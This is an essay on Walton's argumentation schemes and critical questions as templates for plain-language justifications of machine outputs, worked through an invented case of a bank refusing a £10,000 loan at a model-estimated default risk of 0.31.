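# Walton's Argumentation Schemes as Templates for Justifying Machine Outputs in Plain Language

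## What argumentation schemes and critical questions are

An argumentation scheme (also called an argument scheme) is a named pattern of everyday argument, with slots that a speaker fills with the facts of a case. Examples include arguing from what an expert says and arguing from the good or bad consequences of an act. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued several dozen schemes and gave each a short list of critical questions for testing arguments of that pattern. A critical question that has no good answer can defeat the argument. Researchers in artificial intelligence have since adopted the schemes, and some use them as templates for sentences that tell a patient, a doctor or a loan applicant why they should accept a machine's output.

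### A pattern with slots

Walton, Reed and Macagno's *Argumentation Schemes* (2008) starts with two hikers in Banff. Bob points to some marks on the path and tells Helen that they look like bear tracks, so a bear must have come this way. Bob has given an argument because he offers some statements, the premises, to support another, the conclusion that a bear passed. He states one premise, that the marks look like bear tracks, and leaves the other unsaid, that a bear has generally been where there are such marks.

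The word "generally" matters because somebody could have planted the tracks as a joke. If Helen finds out that somebody did, she should give up the conclusion, even though both premises are still true. Such an argument is defeasible, meaning it supports its conclusion for now but new information can overturn it. In a valid deductive argument, the conclusion follows from the premises no matter what else she learns.

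Replacing the bear and the tracks in Bob's argument with variables gives the scheme that Walton called argument from sign: A is true here; B is generally true when its sign, A, is true; therefore B is true here. Inferring measles from red spots, or a storm from a falling barometer, follows the same scheme. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) recounts that Walton thought every defeasible scheme was in principle a special case of one very general form, defeasible modus ponens: if A then, as a rule, B; A; so presumably B. On this view, schemes differ in the content of the rule and in the ways that such a rule tends to fail.

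### Where the catalogue came from

Aristotle collected common types of argument, which he called topics, as building blocks for debate. His formal logic came to dominate the field, and the topics received less attention for about two thousand years. Arthur Hastings set the modern format in a 1963 doctoral thesis at Northwestern University, where he wrote out the premises and conclusion of each type of argument and added critical questions for each. Few people built on his work for decades.

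Walton adopted the format in a 1996 book on presumptive reasoning, which justifies a conclusion until somebody gives grounds against it. Walton later counted twenty-nine schemes in that book, while Walton and colleagues put the number at twenty-six, "depending on how you count them". Their 2008 compendium has sixty-five, nearly all gathered from earlier writers, though people who cite it usually say about sixty.

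Logic textbooks had long classified many of these patterns as fallacies. They treated an appeal to expert opinion, for instance, as a fallacious appeal to authority. But courts could hardly work without ballistics and DNA experts, and Walton and colleagues concluded that the useful task is to judge, case by case, whether such an argument is strong or weak.

According to J. Anthony Blair (1998), in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning*, an entry in Walton's 1996 book describes the pattern of argument, words it with letters as placeholders, lists the critical questions, and gives at least one real or invented example. Walton then discusses how the scheme relates to others, which fallacies go with it, and where people tend to use it.

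Hastings wrote one premise of each scheme as a "warrant", a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who set out another model of argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In Toulmin's model, the claim is what the speaker wants others to accept, and the data are the facts given to support it. The warrant is the general rule that makes those facts relevant, and the rebuttal names the circumstances in which the rule fails. Bob claims that a bear passed, and his data are the marks. His warrant is that such marks generally come from bears, and the rebuttal is "unless somebody planted them".

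Toulmin's model divides every argument into the same parts, whereas each of Walton's schemes applies to one type of argument. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, therefore uses Toulmin's model to determine what an evaluator should extract from an argument and Walton's schemes to determine what to ask about it. Several experiments on justifications of machine outputs use Toulmin's parts instead of schemes. However, as Hahn and Tešić (2023) point out in *Argument and Explanation*, nothing in Toulmin's model shows whether a reason is any good. A statement counts as data because somebody put it forward as data, so a silly reason fits the model as well as a sensible one.

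### What a critical question does

Walton took two critical questions for argument from sign from Hastings: how strong is the correlation between the sign and the thing it signifies, and would some other event account for the sign more reliably? If Helen accepts Bob's premises and asks neither question, she should accept his conclusion provisionally. If she asks whether a large dog could have made the marks and Bob has no adequate answer, his argument defaults, so it no longer gives her a reason to believe that a bear made them. A good answer, such as that the prints are far too wide for a dog, restores the argument to its earlier weight. One hiker could go through these steps alone, because proponent and questioner are roles rather than persons, as Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007) note in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*.

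Suppose Helen and Bob then meet a park ranger, who tells them that a bear came through at dawn. Their conclusion now rests partly on an argument from expert opinion. Walton's critical questions for that scheme concern the ranger's credibility as an expert, her field, exactly what she said, her personal reliability, the views of other experts and the evidence for her claim.

Blair complained that Walton listed the critical questions for each scheme, such as these six, without a principle for choosing them. Godden and Walton (2007) replied with one in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*. A good argument has acceptable premises that are relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to support it. A critical question belongs on the list if it tests one of these properties at a point where arguments of that type commonly fail. Asking whether animal tracks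 are within the ranger's field challenges a premise. Asking whether other rangers agree tests sufficiency, because disagreement would both weaken her word and be evidence for the opposite conclusion.

An argument can therefore still fail when every critical question has a good answer. Blair had held that if the answers to all the questions show that no rebutting condition applies, "there is simply no reason whatever to deny the conclusion". Godden and Walton disagreed, because the list of questions covers only typical failures, and an argument may fail in an untypical way. They seem right, since a defeasible argument stays open to new facts, and nobody can list all such facts in advance. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024), a study of how to produce critical questions automatically, found no successful attempt to specify what makes one valid, so there is not yet a reliable test for what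 belongs on the list.

### Who has to bring the evidence

When two people disagree, the burden of proof is on the one who loses the point if neither produces evidence. A plausible argument moves that burden to the other person, so once Bob has pointed to the tracks, it is up to Helen to object. Scholars disagree about what happens if she only asks a critical question, and Gordon and colleagues named the two positions. On the "shifting burden" theory, the question alone defeats Bob's argument until he answers it. On the "backup evidence" theory, the question has no effect until Helen supports it with evidence.

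Both theories give bad results if people apply them to every question. Under the shifting burden theory, a stubborn listener can defeat any argument by asking questions without offering evidence, for example whether the ranger is lying, unsure or biased. Under the backup evidence theory, a listener with a reasonable doubt cannot defeat the argument if the evidence for that doubt is out of reach.

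Robert Pinto, a persistent critic of the standard account, observed that many critical questions allow a perfunctory reply. Asked whether there is any other way to reach a goal, a person can simply answer "none that I can think of". Pinto concluded that critical questions show a critic where to look for counter-evidence, but that the critic must find it. Godden and Walton partly agreed. They held that a speaker can ask the same question in a weak sense, to probe, or in a strong sense, to raise an implicit objection. Someone can ask in the weak sense without having to defend a claim, and the arguer must answer. If the answer is perfunctory, though, the asker must show that it is inadequate. Someone who asks in the strong sense must defend the objection.

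Gordon and colleagues built the same idea into Carneades, a computer model of argument. They represented the critical questions as extra premises of the argument, grouped by who must support them and when.

| Kind of premise | Before anyone questions it | After someone questions it | In the ranger's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | The arguer must support it | The arguer must support it | She said that a bear passed |
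| Assumption | It holds without support | The arguer must support it | She has evidence for what she said |
| Exception | It does no harm unless someone gives evidence for it | The same | She is unreliable |

The shifting burden theory is then right about assumptions, and the backup evidence theory is right about exceptions. For expert opinion, Gordon and colleagues treated the expert's credibility and the evidence behind her opinion as assumptions, and her unreliability and any conflict with other experts as exceptions. They sorted them this way because the burden of proof should fall on whoever has better access to the evidence. It is easier to find one case where a ranger was wrong than to prove that there has never been one.

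They also stressed that the sorting is a matter of policy and depends on the domain. Criminal law, which they used as a test case, splits the burden further. A defendant who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence of it, but the prosecution must then persuade the jury that it was not self-defence.

### Complaints about the catalogue

Walton and colleagues admitted that scholars had developed schemes "in a rough-and-ready way", as aids for students. Blair objected that Walton gave no rationale for his selection and that the order seemed largely arbitrary. Blair also questioned why Walton listed argument from sign and argument from cause to effect as separate schemes, since the first often looks like the second in reverse. He further objected that Walton grouped different kinds of inference under argument from sign. Only a bear's paw can make a genuine bear track, but people bite their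 nails for many reasons besides worry, so inferring worry from nail-biting is a different sort of inference.

Blair also asked how general a scheme should be. Suppose a friend says, "If your arthritis is bothering you, take some ibuprofen; it's what your doctor prescribed." One can read this as an argument about doctors and treatments, or more broadly as one about authorities and solutions to problems. Both readings fit, and Walton's book gives no reason to prefer either.

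Other scholars have built tidier systems. The pragma-dialectical school, which studies argument as a way of resolving differences of opinion, uses only three schemes, based on sign, comparison and cause. Jean Wagemans's Periodic Table of Arguments starts from a fixed set of possible combinations instead of collecting patterns from use. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) calls Walton's classification the most widely used and describes a project to reconcile it with Wagemans's table. Annotators on that project relied on the Argument Scheme Key, a series of either-or choices that leads to one of Walton's schemes. Their need for a key suggests that the schemes are hard to tell apart.

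Godden and Walton reply, in agreement with Blair, that a classification serves a purpose and no single one is correct. A teacher wants a few schemes that students can remember, while a programmer wants precise ones. This is reasonable, but it leaves a problem for anyone writing templates for machine outputs, because the choice of scheme determines the critical questions. If one designer classifies a diagnosis as an argument from sign and another classifies it as an argument from expert opinion, their users will get different questions about the same output, and some may miss the most important one.

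Pinto's deeper objection is that fitting a scheme gives an argument no authority. Plenty of arguments fit a recognised scheme and are bad from the start, so the pattern cannot be what makes the good ones good. In his words, "it isn't the schemes that do the evaluative work". Godden and Walton answered that the same reasoning would discredit valid deductive forms, since an argument can be valid and have false premises. They also compared schemes to fallacies. Just as some instances of a fallacious type are not fallacies, some instances of a scheme are not good arguments, though arguments of that type can normally establish a presumption. But they conceded that using a particular standard on a particular occasion needs its own defence. This concession is the important part for a template, because putting a machine's output into the form of a respectable argument does not make it a good one.

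Hahn and Tešić regard critical questions as an improvement on Toulmin, but they find that the normative basis of the questions "very much remains unexplained". They prefer to use probabilities to measure how far an argument should change a belief. Godden and Walton's three properties explain what each question tests, but not how much a bad answer should lower one's confidence, which the probabilistic approach is meant to work out. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, builds on his earlier paper and reaches the harsher verdict that many of the schemes are fallacious when judged by whether they lead to knowledge.

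### Justifying an output and explaining a model

Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan. The applicant may want to know how the model reached that output, whether she would probably fail to repay, or why the bank should act on the recommendation. An answer to the first question is a model explanation, which describes the process whether or not the output is right. Answering the other two requires a justification, meaning reasons to accept the output or act on it.

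Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, uses credit scoring to show how much explaining an output can differ from justifying it. Common software tools produce feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to an output. Such a tool might report that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40 per cent towards her rejection. That report may be faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output, and still contain no reason to think that people of 55 are bad borrowers. Górski therefore argues that the right to an explanation in EU credit law should include a legal justification. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly holds that feature contributions alone do not amount to a legal or ethical justification.

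A justification can also be reasonable without describing how the model reached its output. Suppose a clerk tells a loan applicant that she missed three payments last year. That is a decent reason for refusing the loan even if the model never saw her payment record, but she would be misled if she took it for an account of what the model did.

Believing an output and acting on it also need separate reasons. A loan applicant may be likely to default, but the bank may still have no right to refuse her on the grounds it used. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) makes a related distinction between epistemic justification, which concerns whether a model's outputs are reliable, and moral justification, which concerns fairness and legitimacy. The paper applies both to the use of a model as a whole, but an applicant usually wants reasons about her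 own case. Huang and Grote cite the philosopher Dishaw, who holds that a justification must supply such reasons.

In *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, Bex and Walton (2011) distinguish arguments from explanations in ordinary talk. An argument is for convincing someone of a claim in doubt, and an explanation is for helping someone understand a fact already accepted. Their example, "the Challenger spacecraft exploded after liftoff because an O-ring failed", is an explanation because nobody doubts the explosion. The word "because" doesn't show which one a sentence is, since it can introduce either a premise or a cause. Hahn and Tešić make the same point with a nibbled piece of cheese, where a mouse would explain the nibbling and the nibbling is an argument that a mouse was there.

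A good argument can support a claim without explaining why it is true. Trudy Govier's *8 Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different* uses an example from Wesley Salmon. Doctors are almost always right when they predict that a child will catch measles, and Dr Smith predicts that Susan will, so she probably will. This is a good reason to expect Susan to catch measles, but it doesn't explain why she would, because the prediction doesn't cause the illness. The argument would be just as good if the prediction came from a well-tested classifier, so a system's track record can justify its output even if its inner workings are opaque.

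One objection to this distinction is that arguments and explanations overlap in practice. S. N. Thomas, who wrote a logic textbook, collected passages that prove a claim and explain it at the same time, and he proposed to stop separating the two. Govier accepted the examples but kept the distinction, arguing that arguments and explanations differ in what the speaker and listener already accept. Michel Dufour then asked who decides whether a claim is certain enough to need explaining instead of proving, and what to say about listeners who have no view. Bex and Walton use the surrounding dialogue to tell arguments and explanations apart, so their approach works only when there is a dialogue.

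The same sentence about a machine output can be an argument or an explanation, depending on the reader. In *Argumentation Theoretical Frameworks for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Demollin, Shaheen and colleagues (2020) imagine a user asking a parole system, "Why is this parole granted?" The system replies that there are no past parole violations. This is an argument to an official who doubts the decision, but an explanation to a prisoner who is glad of it. Demollin and colleagues call the reply a justification, yet they class the exchange as a request for information. Someone who writes a fixed sentence for a screen cannot know which of these readers will see it. Although argument and explanation overlap, it is still necessary to check both whether the sentence is true of the model and whether it supports the output.

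Huang and Grote observe that a model's developers and the authorities who use it bear the burden of showing that it is reliable, while a person who contests an individual decision has to find the error herself. Under the backup evidence theory, she would need evidence before her question counted for anything, but the developer holds the test records. Gordon and colleagues made unreliability an exception for human experts because a critic can usually find evidence of it more easily than the expert can prove its absence. For a machine, the developer mostly has easier access to the evidence than the critic does. By their own principle, reliability should then be an assumption, which the bank has to back up as soon as the applicant asks.

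## Three schemes applied to one machine decision

In an invented case, Dana applies to a bank for a £10,000 loan. The bank's model gives her a default risk of 0.31, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.20, so it refuses her. When a clerk runs the model again with her card debt set to zero and everything else unchanged, the risk is 0.17.

Dana asks why she should accept the refusal. A clerk using argument from expert opinion as a template would reply that a reliable model puts her risk at 0.31. Using argument from cause to effect, the clerk would reply that her card debt makes her likely to default. Using practical reasoning, Walton's scheme for arguing from a goal to an action, the clerk would reply that the bank wants to avoid losing money and that refusing her is a way to do it. The clerk can write any of these replies from the same few numbers, but the numbers alone do not make any of them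 a good argument.

### The model in the expert's place

In the 2008 compendium, argument from expert opinion has two premises. Source E is an expert in a subject area that includes claim A, and E asserts that A is true. The conclusion is that A is true. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, compares this with his first version, from 1989, which concluded only that A "may plausibly be taken to be true". The older wording makes a better template, because a sentence copied from the newer one states the conclusion without qualification.

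Both versions leave out the rule that joins the premises to the conclusion. Lumer complains that most of Walton's schemes have this gap, even where the missing premise would be easy to add. For this scheme, Walton (2005) adds the defeasible rule in *Justification of Argumentation Schemes* that if E is an expert in the area and asserts A, then A is plausibly true.

In Dana's case, the premises are that the model is an expert on whether borrowers repay and that it estimates her risk at 0.31. The conclusion is that her risk is plausibly 0.31. Walton's six questions become questions about data and records.

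| Walton's question | What Dana could ask about the model |
|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is E as an expert source? | How well have its past scores matched what borrowers did? |
| Field: is E an expert in the field that A is in? | Did its training data include people like me and loans like this one? |
| Opinion: what did E assert that implies A? | Was the output "0.31" or "refuse", and what counts as a default? |
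| Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable? | Who built it, who checked it, and what do they gain from the result? |
| Consistency: does A agree with what other experts assert? | Do a credit agency's score and an experienced loan officer agree? |
| Backup evidence: is E's assertion based on evidence? | Are the facts it used about me correct, and do they bear on repayment? |

The opinion question matters more here than it does with most human experts. If the score is calibrated, then of every 1,000 applicants who score 0.31, 310 default and 690 repay. If the bank told all of them "you will default", it would be wrong 690 times. The model's output supports the claim that Dana's risk of default is 0.31, but not the claim that she will default. The bank refuses her by applying its own cut-off to that risk.

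The expertise question is hard to answer because the bank refuses everyone above 0.20, so it never learns whether people at 0.31 would have repaid. To check a score like Dana's, it needs records from a time when it lent more freely, from other lenders, or from loans it made despite a high score. If the bank answers that its model is very accurate, it may be reporting the model's accuracy only on the people it accepted.

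A score can also be accurate for a group overall but inaccurate for people like Dana. Suppose that half of the 1,000 applicants are salaried and half are self-employed, and that 80 of the salaried and 230 of the self-employed default. The total is still 310, so the score is calibrated for the whole group. But the salaried applicants default at a rate of 0.16, which is low enough for the bank to gain by lending to them. If Dana is salaried, the answer to the field question could reverse the decision.

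If Dana asks a question and the bank has no good answer, that doesn't show that she is a safe borrower. Walton uses the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between a rebutter, which is a reason to think the conclusion is false, and an undercutter, which is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion. For example, if an object looks red and you learn that a red light is shining on it, the light is an undercutter. You lose your reason to think the object is red, but it may still be red. If Dana is self-employed, evidence that the model's training data included no self-employed people would undercut the bank's argument and leave her risk unknown. To rebut the argument, she would need something like a signed contract for a well-paid job.

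Some philosophers doubt that expert opinion deserves this much weight. Moti Mizrahi argued in 2013 that experts do only slightly better than chance, so "an expert says A" gives A little or no support. Walton replied that Mizrahi had reduced the scheme to a single premise and had misread its general rule as either a strict logical rule or a statistical one, when it is a rule of thumb that holds until somebody finds an exception. Walton thought the right response to a fallible expert is to question her, and that Mizrahi's figures are a reason to do so.

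The reply is less convincing for a machine. A rule of thumb may be the best available for Dana's doctor, because nobody can count how often the doctor is right about cases like hers. But a bank can count defaults, and if it knows that 310 in 1,000 applicants like her default, "presumably she is a high risk" leaves out information the bank has. The bank should also show that its scores separate good borrowers from bad ones, because a model that gave every applicant the bank's average default rate would be calibrated but would not distinguish Dana from other applicants.

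### Whether a machine can be an expert

Everything so far treats the model as if it could fill the role of expert, which some writers deny. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) draws on the psychologist Ericsson, who defines an expert as someone who has gained special skill or knowledge through experience and instruction, and on Collins and Evans, who hold that experts must also be recognized by others. It adds an account on which expert status depends on "capacities for deliberation and moral judgment". According to the paper, generative AI systems meet none of these conditions, and solving problems somewhat as people do is no reason to accept their outputs unquestioningly.

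The paper is about chatbots, and parts of its argument are weaker when applied to a credit model. A model fitted to a million past loans has learned from a kind of experience, and a regulator's approval is a kind of recognition. Dana is asking whether 0.31 is correct, and a model can produce a correct figure without moral judgement. Deliberation is harder to do without. If a loan officer learns that Dana ran up her card debt during an illness and has since gone back to work, he can see that her record is misleading. The model can take account of this only if it has an input for it.

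*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) gives the opposing case, that a model can be treated as an expert. A model trained on vast amounts of data can find patterns that no human could, so its advantage over a user resembles an expert's advantage over a layperson. Human experts are often opaque to laypeople too, and they still count as experts. The paper also describes a stronger view, AI Preemptionism, which holds that when people recognise a system as an authority in some area, a user should let its output replace her own reasons instead of weighing it alongside them. The usual defence is based on track records. A loan officer who overrides a model more accurate than she is will, on average, be right less often.

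That defence assumes that she can't tell which of the model's outputs are wrong, but the officer who knows about Dana's illness can, at least sometimes. The paper also notes that AI Preemptionism inherits the classic objections to the same view about human authorities. Walton would have resisted it too. He warned of a halo effect that makes people reluctant to question an authority, and of arguers who exploit it by making anyone who asks questions look presumptuous. Both sides still need somebody to check the record before the model counts as an authority, and they disagree only about what a user should do with a single output after that.

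The comparison with opaque human experts is of limited help, because an expert who can't explain her judgement can still be held accountable for it. Walton lists sub-questions about whether an expert is biased, honest and conscientious. A model can be statistically biased, but only the people who build and run it can be honest or conscientious. Dana would have to ask the bank those questions, and the bank has an interest in the answers.

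Walton did not generally restrict his schemes to humans. In *Goal-Based Reasoning for Argumentation*, he wrote that an agent who reasons from goals to actions can be a person, a robot, an animal or a piece of software. He was more guarded about experts. He criticised Alvin Goldman for defining an authority as someone who knows more propositions about a subject, or knows them better, than almost anybody else. Almost any large database would come close to passing a test that counts propositions, so Walton's objection also blocks the quickest argument for treating machines as experts.

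A template writer can avoid the dispute by using argument from sign, which doesn't need a source that asserts something or is honest. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, even though a barometer is not an expert. Walton's argument from position to know is broader than argument from expert opinion, since it requires only that the source be well placed to know the answer, like a passer-by who knows the streets, but it still needs an honest source that asserts something. Using argument from sign, the clerk could tell Dana that a score of 0.31 is a sign of trouble, since about three in ten people with that score default. This sentence seems better than one that calls the model an expert, because it makes the bank responsible for the claim about the correlation. But argument from sign has only two critical questions, so a careful designer would also keep the field and consistency questions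 from argument from expert opinion.

### From the score to a cause

*Causal Argument* (Hahn, Bluhm and Zenker, 2017) gives Walton's wording of argument from cause to effect: generally, if A occurs, then B will (or might) occur; in this case, A occurs (or might occur); therefore, in this case, B will (or might) occur. Applied to Dana, the argument is that heavy card debt generally leads to default, and she has heavy card debt, so she will (or might) default.

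Hastings, whose thesis Walton drew on, had four questions for such arguments. They apply to Dana as follows:

- Is card debt a true cause of default, or does it only go along with it?
- How probable is default, given the correlation?
- Is card debt enough by itself to bring default about?
- Is anything else at work that would interfere, such as savings or a partner's income?

*Critical Questions Generation* uses a shorter list, with questions about how strong the generalisation is and whether other factors could have interfered in the case. It is easier to fit on a screen, but it omits Hastings's question about whether the cause is a true one, which is the question Dana needs most.

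She needs it because the 0.17 comes from running the model twice with one input changed, which shows what moves the score but not what would happen to Dana if her debt went away. The debt may cause defaults, since each month's card payment leaves less money for the loan. Or people with unsteady incomes may both borrow on their cards and miss loan payments in bad months. In that case the debt is a symptom of unsteady income, and the model uses it because it has no good measure of how steady an applicant's income is.

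The difference matters if, for example, Dana's aunt pays off Dana's cards. The score falls to 0.17 and the bank lends. If the debt was a cause, the loan is sound, but if it was a symptom of an unsteady income, Dana's chance of default is still near 0.31 and the bank has lent to someone it meant to refuse. Dana is also worse off, because she has taken on a loan she may be unable to repay after the bank in effect told her that the problem was solved.

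It is easy to get from the true sentence to the doubtful one in small steps.

| What the clerk writes | What would support it |
|---|---|
| "With no card debt, your score would have been 0.17." | The second run of the model |
| "People like you with no card debt default less often." | Repayment records for such people |
| "Your card debt raises your risk of default." | Evidence that the debt itself leads to default |
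| "Pay off your cards and you will be a safer borrower." | Evidence about people who paid off their cards |

The word "risk" makes the slide hard to notice. Bank staff use it to mean the model's output, so "your card debt raised your risk from 0.17 to 0.31" is accurate in their sense, but Dana will probably take it to be about her life. There is experimental evidence that explanations of machine outputs distort people's causal beliefs. *TRACE* requires an evaluator to separate claims about association, what an intervention would do, and what somebody should do. The second sentence in the table is about an association, and the last is about an intervention and also gives advice.

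People also tend to support causal claims by citing a mechanism, which would make the slide worse. Hahn, Bluhm and Zenker report a study of real texts in which Oestermeier and Hesse found that 78.2 per cent of causal arguments did this, as in "his anger caused the accident. It affected his concentration." The next most common type made up 3.9 per cent. A clerk who wants to sound convincing will therefore be tempted to add that card payments leave less money for the loan. This may well be true, but neither run of the model provides evidence for it, and it would sound just as convincing if the debt were only a symptom.

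With an argument from sign, the bank would claim less. The premises would be that Dana has heavy card debt and that heavy card debt generally goes with default, and the conclusion would be that she is more likely to default than someone without it. The argument would hold even if an unsteady income explained both the debt and the default, because a sign doesn't have to be a cause. The 0.17 alone can't support even this argument, because it is the model's output for a hypothetical Dana without card debt. The bank has to look at real applicants who resemble Dana but have no card debt and check that about 17 in 100 of them default. The 0.17 is a guess if the bank's records include hardly any such applicants.

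Walton's compendium also has a scheme that goes from correlation to cause. Its critical questions are whether the correlation is real, whether it is more than a coincidence, and whether some third factor causes both. Its conclusion is as strong as that of the cause-to-effect argument, so the clerk claims less only if he states the correlation and stops there. The scheme is still useful because its premise accurately describes the bank's evidence, and the third question leads Dana directly to consider her income as a possible common cause. Hahn, Bluhm and Zenker point out that statisticians have much better tools than these three questions for getting from correlations to causes. The bank could also run a trial in which it helps some borrowers, chosen at random, to clear their cards and then compares how many default.

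### Whether to refuse the loan

The bank still needs a reason to act, since a lender that charges enough might accept a risk of 0.31. Practical reasoning supplies one. In Walton's basic form, I have a goal, this action is a means to realise it, and therefore I ought, practically speaking, to carry it out. Here the bank's goal is to avoid losses from default, and refusing Dana is a means to that goal, so the bank ought to refuse her.

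This argument is too easy, because refusing any applicant avoids a loss from default, even an applicant with a risk of 0.01. Walton gives an example from Aristotle with the same fault: I should make something good, a house is something good, so at once I make a house. He calls this reasoning "breathless" because the agent acts without considering the alternatives or drawbacks.

What the basic form lacks is any place for amounts. Hahn, Bluhm and Zenker argue that the strength of an argument from consequences depends on both how probable the consequences are and how good or bad they would be. Suppose the bank earns £1,500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £6,000 on one that she doesn't. If p is the chance of default, the expected result of lending is

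1,500 × (1 − p) − 6,000 × p.

This is zero when p = 1,500 / 7,500 = 0.20, which is why the bank sets its cut-off there. At 0.31 the bank expects to earn 0.69 × £1,500 = £1,035 and to lose 0.31 × £6,000 = £1,860, so lending to Dana has an expected loss of £825. At 0.17 it would have an expected gain of £225. The goal in the first premise should therefore be to make loans on which the bank expects a profit, and the second premise has to include the expected loss of £825.

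Once Dana has the figures, she can challenge them, and the score may not be the best one to challenge. If the bank recovers more from defaulters than it thinks and loses only £3,000 each time, the break-even risk rises to 1,500 / 4,500, or 0.33. Her score, still 0.31, is then below the break-even risk, so the bank should lend to her. A justification that mentions only the score and the cut-off gives her no way to find this out.

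In *Critical Questions Generation*, the critical questions for practical reasoning are whether other relevant goals conflict with this one, whether there are alternative actions and which is the most efficient, whether the action has consequences to take into account, and whether it is practically possible. The bank can obviously refuse a loan, so the last question doesn't matter here, but the others do.

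The natural alternative is a smaller loan. If halving it to £5,000 also halves the bank's earnings and losses, to £750 and £3,000, the break-even risk is still 0.20, and at Dana's risk of 0.31 the expected loss is £412.50. A smaller loan helps only if the smaller payments bring her risk below 0.20, and the bank can't learn that by changing the loan amount in the model and checking the new score. That would repeat the mistake it made with the card debt. At a risk of 0.31, the original loan would be worth making if a guarantor cut the bank's loss on default to under about £3,340. It would also be worth making at a price that earned the bank about £2,700 instead of £1,500, provided the higher payments didn't push Dana into default, which they might.

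Walton distinguishes an action that is necessary for a goal from one that is sufficient, and the effect of an alternative on the argument depends on which is claimed. Swatting a mosquito is sufficient to kill it but not necessary, since it could die some other way. Refusing Dana is sufficient to avoid the expected loss. If the clerk writes "we had no choice but to refuse", he is claiming that refusing was necessary, and a single workable alternative makes that false. If he writes only that refusing protects the bank, the alternative leaves his premise true but weakens his conclusion, since the bank could have protected itself and still lent to her.

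Conflicting goals are harder to settle by arithmetic. For every 1,000 applicants like Dana that it refuses, the bank avoids an expected loss of £825,000, and 690 people who would have repaid go without a loan. The formula does not count the harm to them. The bank may have other goals that do, such as serving its neighbourhood or keeping customers who will earn more later, and the law may impose more. *A classification system for argumentation schemes* (Walton and Macagno, 2015) describes a value-based version of the scheme that can include such goals. It names the circumstances, the action, the new circumstances the action would bring about, the goal these would realise and the value the goal would promote. It also has sixteen critical questions, which are too many for a refusal letter.

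The "I" in the scheme is the bank, so the goal is the bank's and the argument is a reason for the bank to refuse. Dana can agree that the argument is good and still find no reason in it to be content. A different goal might give her one. If she defaults, she will have a damaged credit record and perhaps a court judgment, so she and the bank share an interest in her not borrowing more than she can repay. A template that appeals to this shared goal would be more persuasive, but it would be honest only if the bank had considered her interests, and in this case it considered only the £1,500 and £6,000 figures.

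The clerk probably did none of this arithmetic. He has a rule to follow, so the scheme that fits what he did is argument from an established rule. In the version that Walton and Macagno quote, if doing something is the established rule for a person, then that person must do it unless the case is an exception. The bank's rule is to refuse above 0.20, and Dana is above 0.20, so the clerk must refuse. This argument justifies the clerk to his manager. Dana can ask whether she is an exception, but to question the rule itself she needs the practical argument behind it, which a letter that cites only the rule doesn't include.

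These arguments form a chain because the practical argument uses the 0.31 from the argument from expert opinion. Walton illustrates such chains with another of Aristotle's examples: I need a covering, and a cloak is a covering, so I need a cloak; I have to make what I need, so I have to make a cloak. A flaw in an early argument weakens the conclusion, so Dana can attack the refusal by questioning the training data. Researchers have also combined several schemes in this way to justify medical advice.

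### Where the general premise comes from

Each of these arguments rests on a general premise. Experts in an area are usually right about it, card debt generally leads to default, and lenders should avoid loans they expect to lose money on. Berman (2024), in *Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration*, argues that the clerk can't read such premises off many kinds of model. Berman uses Toulmin's terms, in which data support a claim by way of a warrant. His argument also applies to Walton's schemes because *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* (2002) treats the general premise of argument from sign as a Toulmin warrant.

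Berman's example is a model that predicts from people's taste in music whether they are introverts. Suppose it classifies Sam as an introvert, and a feature attribution tool picks out danceability as the most important input. The datum is then that Sam's liking for danceable music scores 0.34 out of a possible 1. The warrant is unclear, because the model may have learned that people at exactly 0.34 are introverts, that people below some threshold are, or something about danceability combined with loudness that nobody could put into words. LIME and SHAP, the two tools Berman discusses, can't show which of these the model learned. He concludes that models such as deep neural networks and random forests yield no warrant, even with such tools.

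Dana's second score shows the same gap. Removing her card debt lowers her score from 0.31 to 0.17. But if the model is a neural network, the same debt might make no difference to another applicant's score and might even lower a third's, so "card debt raises the score" may be false as a general rule even though it is true of Dana.

In what Berman calls a linear additive model, the rule is there to read. Such a model multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

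ŷ = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₘXₘ

Here ŷ is the prediction, each X is an input and each β is a learned coefficient. Berman sets the scales so that zero is the average, and a positive ŷ means "extravert". An input supports a positive prediction if it has the same sign as its coefficient, since their product is then positive, and a negative prediction if the signs differ. The input gives the data, such as "the person likes danceable music". The sign of the coefficient gives the warrant, such as "statistically, people that like danceable music are more extraverted". The size of the product, |βᵢXᵢ|, measures how strong a reason the data and warrant make together, so a program can offer the strongest reason first.

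Logistic regression, a common method for credit scoring, works in this way on the logarithm of the odds. If the bank uses it, the two scores are enough to work out the rule. Dana's odds of default are 0.31 / 0.69, or 0.45, with her card debt and 0.17 / 0.83, or 0.20, without it. The debt multiplies her odds by about 2.2, and the model applies the same factor to everyone who owes as much. For example, an applicant with a score of 0.05 and no card debt would go to about 0.10 with Dana's debt. The clerk can use this rule as a general premise that is faithful to the model.

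A coefficient supports a weaker claim than Berman's wording suggests. It describes what goes with an input when the other inputs stay the same, and "people that like danceable music are more extraverted" leaves that condition out. For example, people with many credit cards might default more often than others overall, yet less often than others with the same total debt. The model would then have a negative coefficient for the number of cards, but the plain sentence "people with many credit cards default less often" would be false. The clerk should add "among applicants who are otherwise alike on our records". Even with that condition, the rule is a correlation, so it can serve as the general premise of an argument from sign but not of one from cause to effect.

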